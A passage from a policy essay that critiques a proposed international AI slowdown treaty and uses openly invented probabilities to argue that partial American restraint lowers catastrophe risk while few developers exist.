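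The proposal assumes that China and all NATO members sign, and that their governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. As evidence for the second assumption, Finke cites a public statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI scientists and executives, who cannot speak for governments. Trump's opposition to a slowdown and the Chinese ministry's response suggest that neither government is nearly that afraid. Finke also expects members to comply mainly to protect their reputations, but a damaged reputation is a much weaker penalty than the loss of trade that supported the ozone treaty.

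### Does one holdout defeat the rest?

American restraint could reduce the danger from AI even without China, unless AI is purely a weakest-link danger like Hirshleifer's sea wall. To use invented numbers, suppose that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 41%. If four of them reduce their own chance to 1%, the total falls to about 14%, though it cannot fall below 10% unless the fifth also reduces its chance.

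The objection about China is, in effect, that the fifth developer becomes more dangerous when the others slow down. In this example, the risk from that developer would have to rise almost fourfold, to about 39%, before the others' restraint did more harm than good. That could happen if it took the lead and cut its safety work to stay ahead. But Chinese developers are still months behind, short of chips and partly dependent on American models, so a modest American slowdown would probably delay them too. For now, partial restraint lowers the risk, as long as the slowdown doesn't exceed the American lead.

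This will change if many more groups become able to build dangerous systems, which cheaper training and open weights both make more likely. With 100 developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 63%, and a few careful companies can hardly reduce it. The months that American companies can gain by acting alone are therefore worth most if governments use them to register chips and negotiate with China while there are still few developers to regulate.
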